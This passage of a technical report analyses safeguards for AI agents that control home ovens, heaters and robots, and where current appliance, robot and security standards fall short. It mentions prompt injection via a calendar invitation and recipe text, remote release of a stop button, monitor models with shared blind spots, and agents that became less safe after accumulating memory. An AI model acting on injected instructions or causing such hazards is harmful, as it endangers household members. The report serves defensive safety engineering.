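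A local stop, such as the hardwired button proposed for the Yarbo robot, should be impossible to undo by remote command. To test this, someone can press the button, send every command the maker's servers can send, including a firmware update, and check that no current flows.

A stop button works only if someone can reach it, and it can create a new hazard when it cuts the power. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button, and a gripper may stay closed on a finger. For such products, the designer has to choose a safe way to stop, such as lowering the body before the motors switch off, even though this takes longer and depends on more parts.

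The product also has to do something sensible when it loses its connection, and this differs from one product to the next.

| Product | Safe response to lost contact | Why the opposite is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Heated bed | Return to a neutral temperature | A sleeper may lie against a hot surface all night |
| Cellar pump | Keep running on its own water sensor | The cellar floods |
| Front-door lock | Stay locked from outside, always open by hand from inside | A family cannot get out in a fire |
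| Robot carrying a hot pan | Put the pan on the nearest clear surface, then stop | An arm that freezes holds boiling water over the floor |
| Mower | Stop the blades at once | Nobody can call off a machine heading for a child |

How long the product should wait before responding depends on how quickly someone could get hurt. A mower moving at half a metre per second covers five metres in ten seconds, so it should stop almost immediately. An oven can and should wait several minutes, because a brief Wi-Fi fault would otherwise spoil a roast. An oven that was heating before a power cut should stay off until somebody restarts it, because the draft of ISO 12100 lists the return of power among the causes of an unexpected start-up. None of these responses helps against a bad command sent over a working connection.

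### Fixed rules between the agent and the device

Ordinary software can check each command before it reaches the device. The draft of ISO 12100 moves its requirements for control systems into the clause on safeguarding, so this check belongs with the safeguards, which come after safer design.

*Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026) gives example rules for a home in which the agent OpenClaw operates devices through Home Assistant. The rules are written in Cedar, a language for defining permissions, and each names the agent, the action, the device and any conditions. The agent may never unlock a door, open the garage or switch off the alarm. It may adjust lights and heating in a group named "comfort devices". It may heat the bedroom only between 6 p.m. and midnight, and only if someone is home. Other rules stop it from disabling automations or changing the system's settings, and anything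 that no rule permits is forbidden.

The essay gives a good reason for such rules. An agent told to make the house comfortable might unlock a door to let in air, without any ill intent or malfunction. A fixed rule prevents this however the request is worded and whatever instructions a calendar invitation contains.

Another advantage of fixed rules is that testers can check them completely, which is impossible for the language model itself. If an oven's rules depend on which of three commands it receives, the hour of the day and whether anyone is home, there are 3 × 24 × 2 = 144 combinations. A program can try them all in a second, so testers don't need the rule of three.

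The rules are weakest in their categories and the facts they depend on. They class a fan heater as a comfort device even when laundry is against it. If the heater runs from a smart plug, the software may not identify it as a heater. Requiring someone to be home would have stopped the family in the car from heating an empty house, but a child in an upstairs bedroom would meet that requirement without noticing the smell of melting plastic. A presence sensor may also be wrong. In one of the essay's examples, the lights stay off because the sensor has counted the dog as a person.

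The location of the check also determines which commands it covers. In the design the essay describes, the agent's software consults the rules, but the forbidden actions remain available in Home Assistant. A second assistant in the same house, or an intruder with the owner's password, could therefore bypass the check. A rule in the oven's firmware applies to every command to the heating element, whatever its source. The essay was written before the three systems were connected, so there are no results on how well the rules work in a home or how often they annoy residents.

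### A second model as monitor

Rules written in advance cannot cover every arrangement of objects on a worktop, so there is a case for using a second model to look at the scene. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to examine a picture of a room and an instruction before the robot acts. The model first draws a box around the object the robot is supposed to handle, then around anything nearby that could make the task dangerous, and then judges whether the task is safe.

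The researchers created 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes for training by having software edit photographs of real rooms. For example, an unsafe scene might show a metal bowl in a microwave, while its safe version shows a ceramic one. They then tested the model on 512 unsafe and 272 safe pictures that were not in the training data. The results are in percent.

| Result | Model before this training | HomeGuard, larger version |
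|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenes flagged | 67.58 | 90.98 |
| Unsafe scenes in which it named the right risk | 33.20 | 74.90 |
| Safe scenes wrongly flagged | 32.62 | 13.14 |

On two other benchmarks, HomeGuard wrongly flagged 25.00% and 30.69% of safe scenes, so its 13.14% false alarm rate may be too low an estimate for a kitchen unlike those in its training data. The boxes seem to keep false alarms down. When the researchers trained the smaller version without rewarding correct box placement, it flagged 90.98% of unsafe scenes but also 42.35% of safe ones. After the full training, it flagged 21.96% of safe scenes.

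HomeGuard's warnings also helped a model that was planning chores. The share of IS-Bench tasks it completed without missing a precaution rose from 29.54% to 45.65%. The share it completed, with or without missed precautions, also rose, from 61.36% to 73.91%, so the warnings did not simply make the planner refuse. Even with the warnings, the planner failed or missed a precaution in more than half of the tasks.

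In the fleet example, a guard that misses 9% of hazardous situations would leave about 860 dangerous events a year, not 95. Even this estimate assumes that HomeGuard's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes. But both are vision-language models that process the same kind of image, and in the IS-Bench test the planner was the model from which the researchers had trained the larger HomeGuard. A maker that wants a monitor to catch hazards the agent misses should start from a different model and preferably give it a different sensor, such as a thermal camera.

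HomeGuard works on still images and takes about ten seconds for each. That is fast enough for a check before an oven starts, but too slow for a moving robot arm. It also won't detect a child who walks in after the image is taken. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

### Warnings, confirmations and reminders

Information for the user comes last in the ISO order because it works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A label can warn the owner not to keep chopping boards in the oven, but a visitor will not have read it, and a family with a small kitchen may ignore it. Alerts can reach someone who is out; Kassraie reports that owners of Samsung's Wi-Fi ranges can get one on their phones when a burner comes on. But the alert arrives after the heating has begun, and the recipient may be asleep or on a plane.

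A request for confirmation is better because nothing happens until the person answers, but it fails when the person cannot see the danger. A parent on the bus who sees "Preheat the oven to 200 °C?" on their phone has no reason to think of the chopping board in the oven. The request is more useful if it shows a current picture of the rack, and better still if someone must press a button on the oven to confirm.

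A reminder in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, is in effect a warning label for the model. Chang and colleagues tested one on all twelve of their language-model agents. The agents already had a sentence telling them that everything in the pictures was real. The reminder added that the people, babies and animals were living beings, not dolls or toys. Harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% of episodes, and refusals because of danger rose from 27.3% to 36.6%. Telling the agents to write down their reasoning before acting did not help, with harm at 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it.

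The reminder is free to add and prevents almost a fifth of the harm, so there is little reason to leave it out. Even with the reminder, harm occurs in nearly a third of the hazardous episodes, and a sentence hidden in a recipe might override it. Chang and colleagues tested the reminder only on hazardous scenes, so it is unknown how often it would cause needless refusals.

### The price of stopping too often

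Dangerous commands are so rare that most of the commands even a good monitor interrupts are harmless. If HomeGuard checked all 365 million commands in the example and wrongly flagged 13.14% of the safe ones, it would raise about 48 million false alarms a year, or about 1,400 for each real hazard it caught. Each household would get more than one false alarm a day. The false alarm rate in real homes would probably be lower, because the researchers built many of the safe test scenes to resemble dangerous ones, and few everyday commands would look so suspicious.

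If a resident needs ten seconds to deal with each false alarm, all the households together spend about 133,000 hours a year on false alarms. The monitor stops roughly 8,600 dangerous events in that time, so residents spend about 15 hours for each event it stops. That is easy to justify if the event could be a kitchen fire.

The larger problem is that people get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. A household that had to confirm every command would approve 10,000 harmless requests, over nearly three years, for each dangerous one, and few people would still be reading them by then. If the company asked only about heat and locks, and these made up one command in 20, the household would get one request every two days and approve about 500 harmless ones for each dangerous one. That is still a lot, but people might read requests that come this rarely.

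Refusing to act can be dangerous. An agent that is never allowed to unlock the door will not let in a carer when the resident has fallen, and one that will not run a heater remotely may leave an old person in a cold flat. People also get around safeguards that annoy them by ticking "always allow", taping down the button or buying a cheaper plug without safeguards. The company should therefore test how often a safeguard interferes with ordinary tasks, and count households that switch it off as failures of the safeguard.

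### Choosing a combination for the oven

The table below sets the safeguards against the likely common causes of failure to show which weaknesses they share. Each cell shows whether the safeguard would still prevent a fire in the countertop oven with a chopping board inside. The button is a wired version of the one from the STPA. Opening the door breaks the heating element's circuit, and only pressing the button on the oven closes it again.

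| Safeguard | Agent guesses wrong, nothing is broken | Camera window is greasy | Somebody steals the maker's credentials | Relay welds shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal fuse at 300 °C | No | No | No | No, but it limits the temperature |
| Wired button | Yes, if people look before they press | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Firmware rule that needs an "empty" report | Yes | No | No, if the thief can replace the firmware | No |
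| Confirmation on the phone | If the person thinks of the board | If the person does not rely on the picture | No, if the thief can answer the request | No |
| Second model using the oven's camera | Often | No | No | No |
| Reminder in the prompt | Sometimes | No | No | No |

The four safeguards at the bottom of the table all depend on software, a person's attention or both, so combining them adds little protection against stolen credentials or a worn relay. The wired button covers every column, but only if the person pressing it looks inside the oven first. The firmware rule complements the button because a clean camera can detect the board that a hurried cook has missed. The design keeps the fuse because other fires start when an oven overheats. With the button in place, nobody can preheat the oven from the bus unless someone has checked it and pressed the button since the door was last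 open.

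## What product safety standards require

Product safety standards largely determine whether an oven's maker has to fit anything like the wired button. In a standard, a committee lists the hazards of one kind of product, sets requirements for dealing with them and describes the tests. The maker sends samples to a laboratory, and if the product passes, a certification body can certify it. The IEC, whose standards cover most household appliances, issues no certificates itself and describes its standards as recommendations (IEC, *Amendment 1*, 2025). Laws give many of these standards force, and in some places regulators presume a product is safe if it meets the right standard.

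Standards committees prefer requirements that an instrument can check, such as limits on the temperature of a handle or the speed of a wheel, because two laboratories that test the same product should get the same result. It is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a model chose a sensible moment to preheat an oven. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a laboratory can fail a product only for breaking a "shall".

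### Tests for an oven

IEC 60335-1 contains the general safety requirements for household appliances. A separate part 2 for each type of appliance, such as ovens or room heaters, adds to or changes them. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), the sixth edition of the general part, covers reasonably foreseeable hazards. Although a toddler may be the person closest to an oven in a home, the standard generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance, or people who cannot use it safely without supervision or instruction.

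For the heating test, the laboratory stands the oven in a corner built from black-painted plywood, runs it and measures how hot the walls, cord and handles get. In the tests for abnormal operation, testers make the oven malfunction, for example by disabling the thermostat or short-circuiting a component. The test may ruin the oven, but the oven must not emit flames. Testers apply electronic faults one at a time, just as analysts consider failures one at a time in FMEA. If an electronic circuit provides the protection, they also test what happens when that circuit has a fault, so the standard covers some pairs of failures.

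The plastics have to pass a glow-wire test, in which a tester presses a hot wire against the part and checks whether the part keeps burning. The test is harsher for appliances that run unattended. Under the 2025 amendment, a laboratory also tests relays inside the appliance, at the highest load that occurs there, for at least a set number of switching cycles.

The committee also considers ordinary household conditions. For portable appliances that stand on suction cups, the amendment has testers check stability with any combination of the cups disabled, and it suggests doing this by, for example, sprinkling flour on the surface. But nearly all of these tests concern the appliance's own parts. The glow-wire test covers the oven's plastic knob but not a plastic chopping board on the rack, although the board gets much hotter.

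### Tests for software

Annex R of IEC 60335-1 applies when an appliance relies on software for safety. It builds on IEC 60730, the standard for automatic controls such as thermostats and timers. IEC 60730 divides software into three classes.

| Class | What depends on the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing that affects safety | Timer for the oven light |
| B | Preventing unsafe operation of the appliance | Electronic cut-out that stops an oven overheating |
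| C | Preventing special hazards, such as an explosion | Burner control in a gas boiler |

For class B and class C, the maker must show that the software copes with a list of faults in the computer it runs on, such as a memory cell stuck at one value, a clock running at the wrong speed, or the program jumping to the wrong place. A class B control can use a single processor that tests itself regularly. A class C control usually needs more, such as two processors that check each other. Annex R has two tables of faults, which roughly match classes B and C.

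These lists suit a program that an engineer wrote and others can read, but they don't cover a model that misjudges the situation while its processor works correctly. The agent can preheat the oven with the board inside even when every memory cell holds the right value.

Annex U, new in the sixth edition, covers appliances that communicate over public networks. UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a certifier's guide, lists the main requirements:

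- The appliance must identify a user or device, verify the identity and check that it has permission before it allows remote communication.
- It must use cryptography and must cope with corrupted or incomplete messages.
- Controls on the appliance take priority over remote commands.
- Safe operation must not depend on remote communication.

Several of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved products that lacked one of these. Makris says a remote command could release the Yarbo robot's stop button after somebody had pressed it at the machine. A rule that local controls take priority should prevent this. The rule about safe operation would help with a bed like Eight Sleep's only if the laboratory considers a bed stuck at 43 °C unsafe. The annex leaves out privacy, so other standards would have to cover the floor plans on DJI's servers.

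Manufacturers may also have to wait to use Annex U. The sixth edition applies only together with a part 2 written for it, and UL Solutions notes that manufacturers may still need older versions while countries adopt the new texts. Two connected appliances sold side by side could therefore be certified under different editions, only one of which has rules on remote access.

### Keeping the model outside the safety function

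The 2025 amendment adds terms for different kinds of software. *Safety-related software* carries out safety functions, and *non-safety-related software* does everything else. *Communication software* enables remote communication over public networks. *Software separation* means that these functions interact only through defined data interfaces, either because they run on different processors or because the maker has properly divided one processor's program, memory and timing, a technique called *partitioning*.

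With these terms, a maker can divide the oven's software as follows:

| Part of the oven | Kind of software | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | Non-safety-related, in the cloud | Ask for a temperature, a start or a stop |
| Wi-Fi module | Communication | Pass requests to the firmware in a fixed format |
| Firmware limit and overheating check | Safety-related | Refuse a request above 250 °C; open the relay |
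| Thermal fuse | None | Cut the current at 300 °C |

Because of this separation, the laboratory examines the firmware and the fuse but does not need to examine the language model. The supplier can replace the model every month without affecting the certificate, as long as the new model can send only the same three requests. In an oven without this separation, a change to the recipe software could corrupt the memory that holds the temperature limit, so the laboratory would have to treat all of the software as safety-related.

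The alternative, putting a learned model inside the safety function, is hard to justify with numbers. Machinery standards grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. In ISO 13849-1, performance level d, a common level for industrial robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of relays and sensors and the way the circuit combines them. A trained network has no such component data. By the rule of three, a maker that relied on testing alone would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one oven or four months for 1,000 ovens. The maker would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

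Separation could discourage the maker from using the oven's camera as a safety check. If the maker declares the firmware rule that requires an "empty" report to be a safety function, the camera software becomes safety-related and must satisfy an annex written for ordinary programs. The maker could more easily call the camera a convenience feature and claim no safety credit for it. That is acceptable if the wired button is the declared safety function and the camera is extra, but it would be a bad outcome if the maker left out the camera check to avoid the paperwork.

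### The chopping-board fire under the appliance standard

In the chopping-board fire, the agent's command was authorised and within the firmware limit. The safety-related software stayed separate, because the agent never touched it. The heating test would not have revealed the hazard either, because the laboratory runs the oven as its maker intends. The oven could therefore pass these tests and still start a fire that destroys the kitchen.

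The rules on remote operation in IEC 60335-1 come closer. For a remote start, somebody has to set how long the appliance will run, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously. Somebody also has to switch a control on the appliance to its remote setting by hand, and the appliance has to show that it is in that setting. This works much like the wired button, except that the general rule doesn't require opening the door to cancel the permission. The fire at five o'clock would therefore still happen if the family had switched the oven to remote that morning or a month earlier.

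An appliance that can run remotely without causing a hazard doesn't need the manual setting. Whether an oven qualifies depends on what the maker and the laboratory assume is inside it. If they assume it is empty, they may conclude that there is no hazard.

Annex U has a similar weakness. UL Solutions explains that the annex does not apply if the appliance meets the standard's other safety clauses without relying on software. An oven with a good thermostat and thermal fuse might qualify, and the standard would then not require any check on who can start it. This exemption makes sense if the only danger is the oven exceeding its limits, because nobody can override a fuse remotely. But the board melts long before the fuse opens, so better hardware could remove the requirement for access checks without making this fire less likely.

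Standards committees have already recognised that switching on a heating appliance automatically can be dangerous. The instructions for many portable heaters warn people not to use them with a timer or any other device that switches them on automatically, because a covered heater can start a fire. This warning comes from the part of IEC 60335 for room heaters, which also includes tests in which the laboratory covers the heater with cloth. Manuals for portable ovens and toasters likewise state that the appliance is not intended for use with an external timer or a separate remote-control system.

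A household that plugs such a heater into a smart plug and gives an assistant access to the plug is acting against the warning, probably without having read it. The makers of the heater and the plug have both complied with their standards, but neither standard makes anyone responsible for testing the heater, the plug and the assistant together. An oven or heater with its own app is easier to regulate, because one company sells the whole combination and the committee can set a test for it.

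### Standards for household robots

Several standards might apply to a robot that works in a home, and their scopes are written partly to avoid overlap. Separate parts of the IEC 60335 series cover robot vacuum cleaners and robot mowers. The main standard for robots that help people is ISO 13482. The edition in force, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, robots that assist a person physically, and robots that carry people.

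ISO has been revising ISO 13482, and in June 2026 the new version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in the approval phase. Intertek, a testing company, advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This suggests that the industry expects a 2026 edition but does not prove ISO has published one.

ISO's 2024 draft of the revision, which may differ from the final text, drops robots that carry people and adds clauses on cyber security and on robots that use lifts. It excludes toys, flying robots, robots faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots and mowers that fall under their own standards. The draft covers a robot with several uses if it covers any one of those uses. Yarbo's yard robot, which can swap its mower for a snowblower, might therefore have to meet more than one standard.

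The draft mainly covers human safety, whereas the 2014 edition can also cover domestic animals and property. Under a narrow reading, a robot that burns an empty kitchen or runs over a dog would fall outside the draft's main scope.

For most hazards, the draft follows ISO 12100's order of safeguards and adds a clause on verification. The hazards listed include batteries, loss of power, unexpected restarts, hot surfaces, collisions, falling over while carrying a load, wear, people failing to notice the robot, and "autonomous decisions and actions". For safety functions such as stopping or limiting speed, the maker rates how severe the injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. These ratings determine how reliable the function has to be.

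This approach works well for a robot on wheels. If its speed limiter fails, another circuit can cut the power, and the robot rolls to a halt. A robot that balances on two legs falls over when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. To test how far existing methods can be applied, a supervision system was built from certified components outside the robot. The methods could be applied to this external system, but the robot's own reaction to a stop signal remained uncertified. The study concerns a partly enclosed industrial workspace, and a living room has no place to install such a system.

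*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, lists a draft ISO standard, 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Prather, who works at the standards organisation ASTM, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that current standards overlook dynamic stability, untrained users and the robot's emotional influence on people. A maker of a household humanoid therefore can't rely on an existing standard to decide how its robot should stop.

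#### IEC 63682

The IEC is preparing a separate standard, IEC 63682, for robots in the home. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) gives the scope as hazards that arise from applying robotic technology to household appliances, for indoor use only. The rationale is that many products people used to operate by hand, such as window cleaners, now do some of the work themselves. In its original proposal, the IEC said the standard would set requirements for "various degrees of autonomy", with ways to verify them. It left hazards from an appliance's own function, such as heating, to the part 2 standard for that appliance.

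A draft went out to national committees for vote and comment in early 2026. BSI dates the British edition to 23 January, and VDE's German edition was open to objections until 15 July. Makers designing a robot for 2027 can read the draft, but they cannot yet know which requirements the final standard will keep.

The original proposal excluded vacuum cleaners, robot mowers and anything covered by ISO 13482, so robots that do the same task could fall under different standards. A robot arm that stirs a pan might be an appliance under IEC 63682, while a humanoid that walks to the cooker and stirs the same pan might be a service robot under ISO 13482, even though the pan is equally hot in both cases. If the humanoid also switches on the cooker over the network, as the NEO head on a shelf did with a television, each device falls under its own standard, and neither standard's scope mentions what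 the two can do together.

#### UL 3300

UL 3300 is an American and Canadian standard for robots that provide services, information, education or entertainment. According to UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), the standard covers only a product's robotic function and supplements the standard that applies to its other functions. It excludes toys, vacuum cleaners, and robots meant to treat, steady or move people, including at home. It could cover a robot that fetches a glass of water, but it excludes one that helps its owner out of a chair.

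UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* describes the main requirements of a robot safety standard. The standard divides robots into classes by height and mass, and each class has its own speed limit and rules for detecting and avoiding objects. This is sensible because a heavier robot hits harder at the same speed. Arms that grasp or slide things must not trap anyone. A robot must use lights or sounds to signal its position and direction, and it must respond appropriately when a child or a frail person behaves unexpectedly. The standard also sets requirements for batteries, fire and electric shock.

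All of these concern the robot's body and the people near it. A robot could keep to its speed limit, avoid every obstacle and trap nobody, yet still put a bottle of medicine down beside a baby. The poisoning scenes in LBJ-Bench test for this kind of harm.

### The criticism that robots and people change each other

Jae-Seong Lee, who studies technology policy at a South Korean research institute, makes a broader criticism of the ISO revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that a robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next, so safety depends on both the robot and the people and is not a fixed property of the machine. For example, a frail resident may step back when a robot approaches, and the robot may interpret this as room to come closer.

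Lee points out that limiting a home robot to the working conditions of a factory would remove the reason to buy it. The standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but according to Lee, it sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the relationship between robot and person.

Lee also asks whose behaviour the committee treats as normal. Care robots are often intended for older people, but older people are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. If a laboratory tests a robot's avoidance with healthy adults, the result may not apply to somebody who shuffles, stops without warning or cannot step aside.

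The committee seems not to have published a reply, but the 2024 draft answers part of the criticism. It has verification clauses for many hazards, including autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. It also tells makers to consider whether some of the body measurements and approach speeds it relies on suit elderly people and children. The introduction to the interview is therefore too sweeping in describing the revision as having no limits or tests. Lee's narrower point is stronger. Collision force and braking distance have established tests, but there is no agreed test for whether a robot's approach makes a person with poor balance step backwards onto a stair.

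A test has to be repeatable, but the way frail people step back varies from person to person and from one time to the next. A laboratory could use a dummy that follows several recorded patterns of movement, including those of people who use walking frames. This would cover only a few of the ways people behave, but it would still be better than a single pattern based on healthy adults.

*ARC* argues that ISO's robot standards have a different gap, because they evaluate a robot's physical behaviour, such as its collision forces, but not whether it can recognise the limits of its authority, handle an ambiguous instruction or decide when to decline. This is largely right, although assessors can raise these questions under a clause on autonomous decisions. The criticism also applies to appliances. The oven's agent had permission to preheat, but no standard covers whether it should have treated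 "Lasagne tonight" as an instruction.

Research on humanoids has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021, most of which were about physical safety, with fewer on cyber security, standards or social effects. This imbalance may partly explain why tests for robots' bodies are so far ahead of tests for their behaviour, because standards committees can only turn methods into requirements once somebody has developed them.

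### AI in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, explains how AI fits into it. The document distinguishes three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera network that stops a robot when it detects a child.
- A safety function without AI around equipment that AI controls, such as a thermal fuse in an oven run by an agent.
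- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a language model that drafts an STPA.

Keeping the agent outside the oven's safety function falls under the second use. TR 5469 also describes a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, like the supervisor Negri added to the warehouse robot.

The document explains why the usual evidence is hard to get for AI inside a safety function. Nobody fully specifies a learned model's behaviour beforehand, and testers cannot examine part of it in isolation. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and conditions may change after release. If the model keeps learning, its behaviour drifts from that of the tested version. The document discusses remedies such as redundant models, better training data and a form of FMEA for the training process.

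As a technical report, TR 5469 contains information and no requirements, so a maker can't be certified for meeting it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements that makers can be certified against. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists part 1 as requirements, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 gives examples. According to ISO/IEC's proposal for part 2, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, and the guidance is to cover how security threats can affect safety. That would connect the network and learned-behaviour layers, which most of the other standards treat separately. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

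Even when TS 22440 is finished, a maker who follows it may overlook the chopping board in the oven. TR 5469 uses the usual engineering definition of a safety function, which achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event", so somebody must name the event first. If the maker's list includes "oven overheats" but not "oven heats with something inside that can burn", the maker can apply every requirement correctly and still miss the second hazard. The maker would therefore have to list the hazards using STPA before applying the standard. The developers of the ML FMEA found that their own method also needed a hazard list first.

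### Security standards

ETSI EN 303 645 is a European standard for the security of connected consumer products. Among other things, it requires that passwords be unique to each device or chosen by the user, that makers give people a way to report vulnerabilities, and that devices check the data they receive. Yarbo's shared administrator password would break the password rule.

The standard also recommends, but does not require, that devices keep working locally when they lose network access. Eight Sleep's beds did not keep working, but a laboratory could not have failed them for it because the provision is only a recommendation.

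ETSI EN 303 645 covers devices and their interactions with the services behind them, but not the services themselves. The DJI Romo has certificates under this standard and EN 18031. An assessor could have examined the robot properly without having any reason to test DJI's servers, where the flaw was. A buyer who sees the certificate will probably assume that it covers the whole product.

EN 18031 is newer and applies to radio equipment, which includes almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Its three parts cover protecting the network, protecting personal data and preventing financial fraud. The standard covers what an attacker could do to the data and the network, but it does not rank weaknesses by the harm the equipment can do to a person. The assessment is therefore much the same for a lamp and a heater with the same radio module.

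Neither standard would have prevented the calendar invitation from switching on the boiler. Checks on incoming data reject messages with the wrong format or an impossible value, and a request to turn on a boiler has neither. The instructions that led to the request were ordinary text in a service that the boiler's maker does not run.

### The standards against the four layers

The table shows what each standard covers, judged from published texts, drafts and scopes.

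| Standard | Materials | Actuators | Network | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60335-1, edition 6, with IEC 60730 | The appliance's own parts; some part 2s add outside objects, such as cloth on a heater | Tested in normal use and with faults | Annex U, unless safety does not rely on software | Left outside the safety function |
| ISO 13482, 2024 draft | Hot surfaces, batteries, wear | Force, speed, stability, stopping | Clause on cyber security | Clause on autonomous decisions; no agreed test of judgement |
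| IEC 63682, 2026 draft | Hazards of the appliance's own job left to each part 2, under the original proposal | Robotic movement indoors | Not mentioned in the scope | Degrees of autonomy |
| UL 3300 | Batteries, fire, shock | Speed, obstacle detection, trapping | Not among the main requirements | Only through the response to people nearby |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | – | – | Effects of security threats on safety, in TS 22440 | Main subject, but only for hazards already on the list |
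| ETSI EN 303 645 and EN 18031 | – | – | The device, but not the maker's servers | – |

None of these standards clearly requires makers to look for harm caused by interactions between layers when every part works correctly. The ISO 13482 draft comes closest. It has clauses on all four layers and refers makers to the risk assessment in ISO 12100, so a team could meet it with an STPA that includes the chopping board, but could probably also meet it by assessing each clause separately.

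A maker can hold certificates under three of these standards without anyone having tested its oven with a chopping board inside. Such a test would be easy to write, because the oven's STPA already includes one that measures the current in the heating element with a board inside, and two laboratories would get the same result from it.

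## Keeping the analysis valid after sale

A certificate covers the oven as the laboratory tested it. Five years later the oven will still have its wired button, but a different model will probably be sending the commands, and the maker may have changed the firmware twenty times. The FMEA and STPA tables describe one combination of hardware, software and surroundings, so when any of these changes, part of the analysis is no longer valid.

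The most frequent change after sale will probably be a new cloud model from the supplier. Firmware updates can remove a safeguard or undo a repair, as Yarbo's did when they restored the shared password. The maker may also give the agent a new command. If that command is "extend heating by 30 minutes", an agent that sends it repeatedly can keep the oven on all night, even though every start command still has an end time. The household may also change the setup, for example by connecting the smoke alarm to the same assistant.

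Some agents also change through use, without an update, because they keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them later. The oven's agent doesn't keep notes, but its next model might come with memory turned on.

### When practice makes an agent less careful

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested how such a memory affects safety. Their household experiments used SafeAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated home. Agents first practised on 269 harmless tasks. Software condensed the experience into short notes, and the agent received the three most relevant ones with each new task. The underlying model stayed the same. The researchers then gave the agents 269 hazardous instructions and counted how often they responded unsafely. The table gives the results for five of the seven models, in percent.

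| Model | Unsafe before practice | Unsafe after practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Average of all seven | 22.5 | 30.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 went from about 66 unsafe responses to 98. The smallest rise, nine responses for Qwen3-235B, could be chance, but all seven models are unlikely to have gotten worse by chance. In a second experiment, the memory kept growing during use, and the researchers repeated the safety test every 20 tasks. The share of unsafe responses rose early, and no model returned to its starting level.

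A longer prompt does not explain the rise. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.5%, the same as before practice, and the other models they checked stayed within about three points of their starting scores or fell below them.

The notes mostly describe how to get things done. In one, the advice was to concentrate on the objects that the task needs and not search for unrelated ones. This helps an agent find a lamp, but gives it less reason to check whether there is a chopping board in the oven. People who read the household cases in which notes had turned a safe response from GPT-4o into an unsafe one attributed 52.9% of them to an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. In another 26.5%, the note had only corrected the format of the agent's answer, so that a plan which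 used to fail now worked. Those agents had become more capable rather than less careful, much as π0.5 did more harm after further training improved its skills.

In tests on websites, adding notes about refused tasks kept the unsafe share down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o judge the responses, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current product. The direction of the effect is still enough reason to test an agent with a full memory as well as an empty one.

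*SEABench* (2026) offers a better pattern for such a test because all its safety tasks can be completed safely. It first rewards a habit, such as working quickly, on ordinary tasks, then checks whether the agent keeps to the habit where it is unsafe. An oven maker could praise the agent for quick preheating over 200 dinners, then send a request while there is a board on the rack. Attackers can also exploit memory by planting harmful experience, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists several test sets for such attacks. The simplest precaution is to let the oven's agent remember the family's food preferences, such as crisp lasagne, but nothing about how it operated the oven.

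### Writing down what the analysis assumes

A team can only notice that an analysis has expired if it knows what the analysis relied on. For the oven, with the safeguards chosen earlier, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | What relies on it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has three commands: set temperature, start and stop | Table of unsafe control actions | New command in an app update |
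| Firmware refuses a remote start without a recent "empty" report | Protection when a cook presses the button without looking | Firmware update; new camera software |
| After the door opens, only the button in the kitchen can restore power to the element | Protection against any remote command | Cheaper switch; redesigned circuit |
| Agent keeps no memory between requests | Tests with a fresh agent | New model with memory switched on |
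| Agent cannot silence the smoke alarm | Warning when something burns | Household connects the alarm |
| People usually look inside before pressing the button | Value of the button | Habit |

The last assumption can become false without a software update to prompt a review. People may look carefully in the first month and press without thinking by the second year, so the team needs a review date as well as a list of changes. The team would learn more from watching a dozen households cook than from a questionnaire.

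Each kind of change then gets its own list of entries to reopen and tests to repeat:

| Change | Entries to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | Agent's FMEA rows; reasons it might give each unsafe command | Dinner messages, hidden instructions, recipes, meat |
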